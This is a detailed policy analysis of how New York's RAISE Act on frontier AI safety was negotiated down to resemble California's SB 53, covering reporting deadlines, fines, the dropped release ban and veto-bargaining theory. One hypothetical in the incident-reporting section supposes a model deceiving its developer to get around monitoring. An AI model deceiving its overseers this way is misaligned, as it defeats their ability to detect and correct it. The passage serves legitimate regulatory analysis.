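Hochul might have wanted California's text because companies would otherwise have had different duties in the two states. If New York had kept the June text, a large developer would have written a "safety and security protocol" for New York on reducing the risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. For California it would have written a "frontier AI framework" about "catastrophic risk", which has a lower casualty threshold. If something went wrong, it would have had to apply two definitions of an incident and report to different agencies on different schedules. A startup that had spent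 $150 million on computing but had almost no revenue would have faced New York's full requirements but only California's lighter ones.

These differences would have cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. Developers generally don't build separate versions of their models for the two states, and with a common text, a company can write one framework and use it in both. Cooley's lawyers concluded that the final laws are similar enough that companies could feasibly harmonize their compliance. They also noted that companies would have a year's experience with California's rules before New York's took effect.

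Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology industry group, made the same argument in its statement on the signing. It called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and said companies operating across state lines would have clearer expectations.

But the argument does not require identical laws, because a company can often satisfy two different laws by following the stricter one. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. These companies also spend so much on training that a second set of documents would cost little by comparison. Lapowsky's sources also said that the redline went further than New York's own industry had asked. They said that in talks with lawmakers, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

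The stronger reason for a single text was the threat from Washington. Trump's order of 11 December directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The administration complained that companies would have to follow 50 different sets of rules. That complaint would be harder to make if the two most important technology states adopted the same rules. Lapowsky reported that some people had already suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard, and adoption by a second large state would strengthen the case for it.

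Matching California could also help in court. Judges read the Constitution's commerce clause as limiting how much a state may burden trade with other states, a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the federal government might use this doctrine to argue that complying with New York's unique standards effectively dictates how a developer manages its model everywhere. That argument would be weaker if New York's standards matched California's.

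In her signing statement, Hochul complained that the federal government was lagging behind, but she did not make this legal argument. She sent the redline two days before Trump signed his order, so the timing doesn't show that the order prompted the redline, although she knew by then that the order was coming.

The common text may provide little protection. Writing for the law firm Skadden in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) still expected the Commerce Department to treat the RAISE Act as burdensome and thought a federal lawsuit likely. They predicted that the administration would call the New York and California laws the first steps in a patchwork. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described both states'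 laws as possible prime targets. If a court decided that California's disclosure rules unconstitutionally compel companies to speak, New York's nearly identical rules would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

### The case for going beyond California

The sponsors and their allies thought Hochul was treating California's law, SB 53, as a maximum rather than a minimum. One of Lapowsky's sources said it "was always meant to be a floor" and that the redline would make it the ceiling. After the signing, Bores told City & State that the final deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and he called California's law a first step.

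This has some merit, since SB 53's findings allow for further legislation. But Newsom had also offered the law as a blueprint for other states, so copying it was hardly a misuse. Lapowsky's sources also described the RAISE Act as meant to build on SB 53. Its supporters may have seen it that way by December, but that can't have been the legislature's plan in June, because SB 53 did not yet contain the rules that New York was supposed to be building on.

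They also argued that repeating California's law would be redundant. States often have good reason to copy one another's consumer laws, since privacy rights for Californians don't protect New Yorkers until their own legislature acts. A safety law for AI developers works differently, as Lapowsky pointed out, because it regulates how a company builds and releases its models. Once California has made a developer publish a safety framework, anyone in New York can read it. A second law requiring the same framework adds little, and one source saw hardly any difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill.

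That is a slight overstatement, because even an exact copy would have let New York's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules, so enforcement would no longer have depended entirely on officials in California. New York would also have had its own law if California later weakened or repealed SB 53. And a New York law could matter for developers based there, because SB 53 might not cover all of them. Cooley points out that SB 53 doesn't say how far it applies outside California, and that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state.

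Still, most major developers are in California and already had to comply with SB 53. For them, the redline offered New Yorkers a second enforcer but almost no new duties. The bill the sponsors had passed went further. It could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, and it covered developers that spent heavily on computing but had little revenue. It also covered some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones through a technique called knowledge distillation. Lapowsky's sources said that lawmakers included this rule to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one complained that Hochul's office had "let China off the hook" by dropping it.

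Hochul could argue that a law matching California's would cost companies little, and the sponsors could reply that it would achieve little for the same reason. Her case was strongest where the two bills differed only in terminology or paperwork, and much weaker for removing the ban on dangerous releases. Removing the ban made the two states' laws more alike, but it also took out the only rule in the RAISE Act that could have kept a model off the market.

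### How the stalemate ended

After the redline, the sponsors had less than two weeks left. Bores was already pressing Hochul to sign the bill and had recently held a fundraiser for her. Meanwhile, a pro-industry super PAC was running ads against him in his race for Congress. Outside groups now joined the public campaign.

On 12 December a group of parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which is critical of large technology companies, published the letter. The parents said that some of them had lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media, and they accused some of the world's largest AI companies of lobbying against even the most basic safety requirements. More than 150 parents signed, according to a report in The Verge that the Tech Oversight Project circulated three days later.

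The letter gave the sponsors the support of a sympathetic group of constituents, but the bill had little to do with the harms those parents described. A chatbot that encouraged one child to commit suicide would have fallen far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. The parents' argument was about whether the state would stand up to AI companies. Hochul was presenting herself as a governor who protected children and families, and a veto would have made it hard for her to say she had stood up to the companies. But she could still say so if she signed a rewritten bill, so the letter gave her more reason to avoid a veto than to keep the original text.

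Legislative leaders had more direct power over the outcome. Hochul needed both houses to pass a second bill containing her changes, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie and Senate Majority Leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins largely control what comes to a vote, so winning over Bores and Gounardes alone would not have been enough. Route Fifty's sources said "leaders" would not accept a straight copy of SB 53, and City & State credits legislative leaders with strengthening Hochul's proposal. Neither account says what the leaders told Hochul, or whether Heastie and Stewart-Cousins spoke to her themselves.

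Others credit the sponsors. According to Axios, Bores said he, Gounardes and Hochul had negotiated successfully during the final week, and MultiState describes a compromise between Bores and Hochul. These accounts are all compatible, since the sponsors could have worked out the wording while the leaders' resistance gave Hochul a reason to keep talking.

Hochul and the sponsors had a deal by Friday 19 December, which kept California's text as the base. Hochul accepted a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new oversight office and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. DWT's first analysis says she had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. The sponsors gave up the ban and the coverage based on computing costs.

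Hochul's offer turned out not to be final. She may have been bluffing, hoping that the legislature would give in as the deadline approached, or she may have meant it at first and then decided that a few additions were better than a veto, which would have left New York with no law a week after Trump's order. Her public statements don't show which. Either way, the sources who reported an ultimatum described her position accurately enough, but she held it for only days.

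Both sides then claimed success. Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that New York was setting the national standard, though most of the law's text came from California. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said they had won despite millions of dollars in lobbying and listed what their law required beyond SB 53, but did not mention that the ban would be removed. Levi and colleagues report that some AI safety advocates said the amendments had considerably watered down the bill.

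### What Hochul wrote when she signed

Hochul's approval memorandum and her press statement give different reasons for the rewrite. Berman and Oberfield quote her as writing in the memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The passages that they and DWT quote do not mention California or federal preemption.

Her complaint has some substance. The June bill required developers to adopt safeguards against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that would create one. Because there is no objective measure of unreasonable risk, a company could have tested extensively, released its model in good faith and learned only from a court that its precautions were inadequate. The replacement is easier to follow. It lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover.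 It also specifies what a developer must publish with each new model, which the June text did not require.

The replacement, however, sets specific rules for paperwork but no standard for how safe a model must be before release. A developer has to explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses its own thresholds. It also has to describe its precautions, follow its own framework and avoid misleading statements. If the problem with the June bill was that its safety standard was too vague, Hochul could have asked for a clearer one, but she removed it. Her objection is more convincing as an argument for disclosure rules than as a reason to drop the ban.

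In the memorandum, Hochul also described a very large change in modest terms. She wrote that she had agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications", and she named a requirement to publish frameworks with standardized criteria, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to receive the reports. She did not mention in that passage that the legislature had agreed to repeal the bill's entire main article.

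### From the agreement to the statute

Bores introduced the amending bill in the Assembly as A. 9449 on 6 January 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026). Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S. 8828, two days later. The Assembly substituted the Senate bill for its own in February, so S. 8828 was the version that became law.

| Step | RAISE Act (S. 6953) | Amending bill (S. 8828) |
|---|---|---|
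| Senate vote | 12 June 2025, 58 to 1 | 28 January 2026, 58 to 1 |
| Assembly passage | 12 June 2025 | 11 March 2026 |
| Delivery to Hochul | 9 December 2025 | 20 March 2026 |
| Signature | 19 December 2025, chapter 699 | 27 March 2026, chapter 96 |

PRIA's *New York S 8828* and BillSponsor give the same dates for the amending bill. Hochul received it nine days after the Assembly passed it, compared with 180 days for the original. The identical Senate votes suggest that the tally is a poor measure of how strongly senators preferred one version over the other. Almost all of them voted for a ban on dangerous releases in June and for its repeal in January. The Senate roll call in FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* (2026) lists both Gounardes and Stewart-Cousins among the yes votes.

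PRIA lists only one version of S. 8828, so the legislature did not change the bill between January and March. Any changes must have been made before the bill was introduced, less than three weeks after the signature. The text differs from the December accounts in three ways, none of them large.

The first is about when the 72 hours begin. In the memorandum, Hochul wrote that companies would report within 72 hours of "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. Under the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours also begin when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Otherwise, a company could delay its report by delaying its conclusion. The sponsors had described this broader rule in their release on 19 December, and City & State had reported it too, so it was not a late gain for them. Hochul's memorandum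 seems simply to have left it out.

S. 8828 also omits a sentence from the memorandum. Hochul had written that if an unaffiliated third party modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. Berman and Oberfield considered this a critical protection against liability. The omission probably makes little difference to developers, because the law doesn't stop them from explaining what they don't know, and another clause lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for any harm.

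Finally, the statute bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement with the new office every two years, naming their main owners and contacts. Neither the sponsors' release nor the quoted parts of the memorandum mentions this requirement. The release does say that developers will pay fees to fund the office. The negotiators may have agreed on the filing when they agreed on the fees, or added it while drafting.

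The final text therefore kept to the December bargain, in which Hochul got California's structure and the sponsors got their additions. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendments, Gounardes introduced a bill, listed in Smith Moses (2026) as S. 10373, on third-party verification of developers' compliance. He was trying to revive one of the four things Bores had originally asked for, which the two sponsors had dropped before Hochul received their bill.

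## What the sponsors kept and what they gave up

Newsom and Hochul signed laws that share most of their wording, so Wiener, Gounardes and Bores gave up many of the same things. The table below compares five versions of the rules. The text of SB 1047 comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The text of SB 53 comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Both versions of the RAISE Act come from the New York State Senate. The column for Hochul's redline has gaps because it relies on what people who had read the redline told reporters.

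| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | Hochul's redline | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus expensive fine-tunes | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
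| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not reported | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Not reported | None |
| Incident deadline and trigger | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 15 days, once an incident has definitely happened | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
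| Incidents that have harmed no one | Reportable if they raise the risk of critical harm | Only a model deceiving its developer | Reportable if they raise the risk of critical harm | Reportedly not | Only a model deceiving its developer |
| Maximum fines | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
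| Models distilled from larger ones | No separate rule | No separate rule | Yes, if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle safety risks | No rule | Not reported | No rule |
| Oversight office | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services | No new office | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

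### The ban on dangerous releases

SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act both barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both bans also covered a developer's internal use of such a model. The June text defined "deploy" to include using a model for anything other than training, testing or complying with the law. According to the source who described the redline to Axios, Hochul's office removed the RAISE Act's ban, along with a requirement for detailed safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm.

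Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large developer could find in testing that its model helps people build biological weapons, publish a summary of that result and release the model anyway. Lapowsky pointed out this gap in the redline, and it remains in the law Hochul signed.

The sponsors had wanted a rule that companies could not change. Instead, large developers must follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. If a company promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model, releasing one would break the law. But the company can later weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

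It is hard to say how often the attorney general would have enforced the ban. Mowshowitz (2025), who supported the June bill, noted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause reading, that the attorney general could have acted against inadequate precautions before any critical harm occurred. The state could have asked for a court order as well as a fine. But a standard this vague would have made such a case hard to win, and the main evidence would probably have been the company's own tests. The ban might have worked mostly as a threat, making a company's lawyers nervous about releasing a model that had tested badly.

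The June bill would also have given the state better evidence for such a case. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the attorney general could have demanded a copy of the safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required. The amended act contains neither rule. Its penalty section doesn't mention court orders either, although the attorney general may be able to seek one under other New York law.

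Only SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down and to describe when they would do so. The requirement was narrower than the term "kill switch" implies, because state officials could not have ordered a shutdown without going to court, and it didn't cover copies of a model outside the developer's control.

### A startup with an expensive model and no revenue

Suppose a startup has spent $200 million on computing to train one model, using more than 10^26 operations, and has almost no revenue. This is plausible, because, as City & State notes, many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little. The five versions would treat the company very differently:

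- **SB 1047 as passed:** The startup has every duty in the bill, including yearly audits. If a violation causes harm or an imminent threat, the maximum fine is $20 million the first time and $60 million after that.
- **SB 53 as signed:** The startup has only the lighter duties. With each new model it publishes basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework.
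- **RAISE Act as passed:** The startup has every duty, including the ban on dangerous releases, and risks fines of up to $10 million and then $30 million.
- **Hochul's redline:** By Lapowsky's account, the main duties don't apply. If the redline followed SB 53 as closely as the sources said, the startup has the same light duties as in California.
- **RAISE Act as amended:** The startup has California's light duties, but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and no whistleblower rule.

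The gap is wider than this list suggests, because both final laws set fines only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If the startup hid a critical safety incident, it would break both laws but face no fine under either. (California employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can still sue.) Incident reporting in New York is therefore close to voluntary for smaller frontier developers, although DWT correctly lists it as a duty of all frontier developers there.

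But few companies can spend $200 million on a model without soon earning a good deal from it, and MultiState concluded that both tests cover the most advanced developers. The revenue figure also includes affiliates' revenue, so a large corporation could not avoid the full duties by moving its AI lab into a subsidiary with no sales.

In one respect the new test is broader than the one the sponsors lost. The June bill covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, unless its developer had distilled it from a larger one. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. If a company with billions in revenue trained such a model for $80 million, the amended act would cover it, but the June bill would not have. Hochul's change also helps startups that have built a powerful model but have not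 yet sold much.

The rule on distilled models, which lawmakers had aimed at companies such as DeepSeek, was also a smaller loss than it looked. The June text imposed duties only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that had made only one distilled model, for $6 million, would have been exempt. In June 2025, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many existing distilled models would have met the $5 million test, and it answered that probably none would. The rule could have mattered more later, mostly for companies that also train large models.

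### A company that suspects an incident but can't prove it

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue finds signs on 1 March that one of its models has been deceiving it to get around monitoring. The engineers think this shows a much higher risk of catastrophe, but they don't confirm it until 20 March.

SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act would require a report by 4 March, because the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the text now in New York's legal code, has the same rule. Under SB 53, the company has 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and the law doesn't define the word. The company could argue that on 1 March it had discovered only a suspicion, which would give it until 4 April, a month later than under the sponsors' version. By City & State's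 account, Hochul's redline would have allowed the same delay, because it required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place.

If the company instead finds signs that someone has stolen the model's weights, but no one has been hurt, SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act would still require a report within 72 hours, as long as the theft raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would not require a report, even of a confirmed theft, unless the theft led to death or bodily injury.

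The sponsors kept their reporting deadline but lost most of the incidents it applied to. The June bill covered four kinds of near miss: a model acting on its own without a user's request, theft or misuse of its weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and unauthorized use. The amended act covers only one kind, a model deceiving its developer. Lapowsky's article described the redline as requiring reports only after harm had occurred. If the redline copied SB 53's definition, that description omits the deception case but is otherwise accurate.

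The 72-hour deadline is also less significant because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's shorter deadline mainly matters for serious incidents that don't pose that imminent risk, and for harm that has already happened.

Quick reporting also takes companies little work. The June bill required the date, the reason the event qualified and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and Mowshowitz thought two sentences would be enough. The amended act adds only a requirement to say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. That probably made the deadline one of the easier things for Hochul to give back.

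### Fines, and an office that can write rules

Hochul's amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a repeat violation fell from 6% of revenue to 0.6%. For the largest companies, either amount is trivial. Berman and Oberfield called the new stakes "modest". The fines matter more because people harmed by a model can't sue under the act (Schwartz, 2026, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), though they couldn't have sued under the June bill either.

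The maximum fines in the June bill were the same as those SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. But SB 1047's maximums would have risen with the cost of training, to $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion. SB 1047 would also have let California's attorney general seek damages.

SB 53 is far weaker than SB 1047 would have been after a disaster, but it is easier to enforce before one because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a missing document, even without harm or an imminent threat. Since late or incomplete documents are more common than catastrophes, the state may use this smaller penalty more often than it would have used SB 1047's larger one.

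The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may turn out to be the sponsors' most valuable gain, though it was not in the bill they passed in June. That bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and it gave no agency power to write rules. Under the amended act, the office can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, and large developers pay its costs. DWT contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency lacks such broad power, and notes that New York's department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade.

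The office can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. That wording might let it ask companies about some of the near misses that the amended act left out, such as a theft of model weights that has hurt no one. It could not use a reporting rule to restore the ban on dangerous releases. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill, listed in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), that would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which suggests he did not expect the existing law to produce them.

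Hochul refused the sponsors several fixed rules and instead gave them an office that she would largely control, because it reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor nominates. The disadvantage for the sponsors is that, unlike a fixed rule, the office can become passive when a new governor takes over.

A smaller change, which the sponsors left out of their list of gains, also gives the office some power over when developers report. Large developers in both states must send summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months unless they propose another schedule. California only requires the developer to tell the state about the new schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

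### The verdicts on the New York deal

Gounardes's claim that New York had "the strongest law in the country" compares the amended act with other states' laws, and in December 2025 the only comparable one was California's SB 53. New York's law is stricter about the reporting deadline, suspected incidents and repeat violations, and its oversight office has more power. California's is stronger on whistleblowers, because the RAISE Act has no rule protecting them. On balance, the claim was fair. By August 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), Illinois had passed a law based on the other two, with additional requirements. New York's had not yet taken effect.

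Bores's claim that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling" is also true, though a single stricter clause would have proved it. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes the governor's press release, in which Bores said the law had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation. That claim is harder to judge because it depends on whether other states treat New York's additions as the new minimum.

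Berman and Oberfield made the same comparison with California and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that New York's law "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53. The disagreement is about what counts as substance. The two lawyers are right if it means requiring developers to make a model safer before releasing it, which New York's additions don't do. The additions affect how soon the state learns about an incident, how much it can ask and what a repeat violation costs.

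In its headline, City & State called the law "watered down" and said that lawmakers "still got some wins". Both descriptions are accurate, because the law is much weaker than the bill that passed in June but somewhat stronger than the one Hochul proposed in December.

The harshest criticism came before the deal. Dayen, writing in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, called Hochul's redline a "gutting" of the bill. Some of this criticism no longer applies. Dayen objected to the 15-day deadline, which the sponsors reversed. Dayen also objected that a description of the developer's general approach had replaced a binding safety protocol. Under SB 53, a developer describes how it "approaches" each subject, while the amended RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That makes a vague answer harder to defend, although the developer still decides what its policy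 is. Dayen's other main objections, to the loss of the ban and the much lower fines, apply almost as much to the final law.

Companies were more positive. Andrews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called having similar laws in the two states "a big step in the right direction". This support is weak evidence that the law requires little, because a company can welcome a law for matching California's even if it would have preferred no law in either state.

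Even free-market think tanks disagreed about these laws. R Street put the signed RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state AI policies. The American Enterprise Institute compared the three state laws in October 2026 and concluded that mandatory transparency was the right starting point. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also called the New York and California laws a starting point, but he meant that legislators should go further.

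### Three baselines

Gounardes and Bores lost most of what made the bill they passed more than a disclosure law. They lost the ban, the duty to put safeguards in place, most near-miss reporting and full coverage of companies with little revenue, and the maximum fines were cut by nine-tenths. They kept the published safety plan and the 72-hour deadline.

There are no reports that the sponsors lost anything compared with Hochul's redline. They gained the shorter deadline, reporting based on reasonable belief, higher fines for repeat violations and more detailed safety plans. They also appear to have gained the new office, since no published account of the redline mentions one.

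The third comparison is with a veto, which would have left New York with no law of its own. Most major developers already had to follow SB 53, so the sponsors' real gain over a veto was their additions to the redline and enforcement by New York's own officials, rather than every clause of the amended act.

Wiener gave up more than the New York sponsors did between his first bill and the final law, but he gained more compared with having no law. SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's strictest rules. After the 2024 veto, though, no state had a frontier AI law, so everything in SB 53 was new for the companies it covered. There is no known opening offer from Newsom to compare SB 53 with.

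### Demands that may have been bargaining chips

These comparisons all treat each clause as something its supporters wanted. But legislators sometimes include demands they expect to trade away, and governors sometimes open with offers they expect to improve. If the sponsors always expected to give up the ban, they conceded less than the table suggests.

The evidence is mixed on whether the sponsors were willing to give up the ban on releasing unsafe models. Bores did not include it among the four things he asked of AI labs when he introduced the RAISE Act. MultiState's analyst added it as a fifth after reading the bill. Bores may have considered the ban less essential, or he may only have left the most controversial item out of a public memo. The ban also survived the amendments that removed outside audits and whistleblower protections before the June vote. The sponsors could have dropped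 it then, but they might equally have been saving it as a concession to the governor.

The same uncertainty applies to Hochul. She started from California's text, which had a 15-day deadline and a $1 million limit on fines. She could later compromise on both without touching the parts she cared about most. If she had planned to do so, the sponsors won back only concessions she was already willing to make.

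## Whether the sponsors could afford to refuse

Gounardes and Bores could have rejected Hochul's terms and dared her to veto the RAISE Act. Whether that made sense depended on what rules AI companies would have faced after a veto, and on how badly Hochul wanted to avoid one. Wiener faced a similar choice in August 2024, when he had to decide how strict a bill to send to Newsom.

### Votes for a bill and votes against a governor

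A veto matters less if the legislature is willing to override it, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Two of the three bills passed with that many votes, though the same legislators might not have voted to override a veto.

| Bill | Final Senate vote | Needed to override | Final Assembly vote | Needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (August 2024) | 30–9 | 27 | 48–16 | 54 |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | 29–8 | 27 | 59–7 | 54 |
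| RAISE Act (June 2025) | 58–1 | 42 | 119–22 | 100 |

SB 1047 passed the Assembly six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) shows that 15 of the 79 members did not vote, so Wiener would have needed six more votes from them or from members who had voted no. That was unusually weak support for a vetoed bill. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses by more than two-thirds.

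More votes would probably not have helped. Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills, on licensing the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, one day before he vetoed SB 1047. The Assembly had passed that bill 70 to 0 on the same day as SB 1047, and the Senate had backed it 38 to 2. Wiener told CalMatters that legislators should be willing to override a governor periodically on important issues. But he said that in the Capitol's culture "veto overrides just don't happen", and he did not call for overriding the SB 1047 veto.

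The RAISE Act passed by much larger margins, but those margins depended on Republicans. *RTFB the RAISE Act* reports that 95 Democrats voted for it in the Assembly and 37 in the Senate, five short of two-thirds in each house. Unless absent Democrats made up the difference, Democratic leaders would have needed Republican votes to override a veto by a governor of their own party.

Neither legislature had overridden a veto in a long time. *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024) dates California's last override of a vetoed bill to July 1979, on a measure restricting the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. Legislators also restored a single spending item in February 1980. Over the next four decades, governors vetoed 8,710 bills and none were overridden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021). Republicans tried to override the veto of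 a state parks bill in 2012. The Democratic leader of the Senate, Darrell Steinberg, responded that overrides were only for issues of "great importance", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto* (2012).

New York's last successful override was in 2006, when a divided legislature restored most of the budget items that Governor George Pataki, a Republican, had struck out. *New York and the Veto–Proof Legislature*, a history by the political scientist Gerald Benjamin in Gotham Gazette, gives that date and describes a later case that is more relevant to the RAISE Act. In 2018 the state Senate voted unanimously to override Governor Andrew Cuomo's veto of a bill to fund full-day kindergarten. The Assembly had also passed the bill unanimously, but Speaker Carl Heastie declined to hold an override vote. Heastie, who was still speaker in December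 2025, called overrides "nuclear options" in City & State's *Democrats in the NY Legislature have supermajorities. They aren’t using them* (2024).

Legislatures rarely override vetoes, even of bills that passed by large majorities. Legislators usually risk little by voting for a bill, but an override publicly defeats the governor, who can retaliate. The political scientist Dan Schnur told CalMatters that governors who have been overridden tend to veto more bills, especially those of the members responsible. Thad Kousser, another political scientist, added that some legislators are happy to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not be seen opposing. In New York the governor also controls the agencies that legislators rely on to help their constituents, and budget talks begin soon after the December vetoes. Jake Dilemani, an Albany consultant, doubted that Hochul would punish anyone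 for an override, but legislators would have had to be fairly sure of that before trying one.

Hochul therefore had little reason to worry about the RAISE Act's 58–1 vote. In 2025 she vetoed 140 of the 856 bills the legislature passed, including more than 60 that passed unanimously (New York Focus, *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025*, 2025). In November 2026 she vetoed a different AI bill with near-unanimous support. It would have required chatbots and similar tools to warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). If she had vetoed the RAISE Act, the sponsors would almost certainly have had to start again.

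### The power to make the last offer

Political scientists have a standard way of analyzing this kind of negotiation, called veto bargaining, which grew out of a study of school budgets. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that these residents can't choose the budget they like best. They can only choose between the proposal and the fallback, which is whatever happens if they reject it. The official who writes the proposal, whom Romer and Rosenthal called the agenda setter, can use this to get more than most residents want.

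Suppose the typical resident wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the budget means closing the schools, the resident will accept almost $20 million. If rejecting it means spending $8 million, the resident will accept at most $12 million. The agenda setter can therefore ask for more when the fallback is worse.

Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to little or no local funding. From 1987 to 1990, a new "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. SB 53 may have helped New York's sponsors in a similar way, because a veto would no longer leave the largest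 AI companies without any rules.

*Veto bargaining* (Cameron, 2000) applied this kind of reasoning to presidents who face a Congress controlled by the other party. A president can extract concessions by vetoing bills or threatening to, and can benefit when Congress is unsure what he will accept. President Harry Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times, and by the time Congress had the votes to override him, it had reduced the cut for the richest taxpayers. The governors and sponsors here all belonged to the same party, so they had more reason to avoid an open fight. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 similarly led Wiener to ask for much less in his next bill.

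### An illustration with numbers

Invented numbers can show how the bargaining works. On a scale of strictness, having no law is 0, the governor's ideal law is 3 and the sponsor's ideal is 10. The governor judges any law by its distance from 3. Having no law is 3 points away, so the governor will sign anything below 6 and veto anything above 6.

In California, the legislature makes the last offer, because the governor can't change the text. If the governor's ideal strictness is 3 and having no law counts as 0, a sponsor who knows this can pass a bill at 5.9. The bill becomes law at almost twice the strictness the governor wanted, because 5.9 is still slightly closer to 3 than 0 is.

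A sponsor who overestimates how much regulation the governor wants may pass a bill that gets vetoed. If he thinks the governor's ideal is 5, he will expect a signature on anything below 10. He may then pass a bill at 9, only for the governor to veto it and leave him with 0. This risk gives the governor a reason to seem less willing to regulate than he is. If he can persuade the sponsor that his ideal is 2, the sponsor will pass a bill just below 4, which is much closer to what the governor really wants. Staying silent can also make a cautious sponsor ask for less, though it makes an accidental veto more likely.

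In New York, the governor can answer a bill at 9 with an offer of 3, which the sponsor takes because the alternative is nothing. The governor could also have offered 3 if the legislature had passed 5.9, so a more modest bill would not have produced a better law. Chapter amendments therefore protect a New York sponsor who misjudges the governor, but they also remove the reward for judging correctly. A California sponsor who passes a bill at 5.9 does better on average than the New York sponsor if his chance of being right about the governor is at least slightly better than even.

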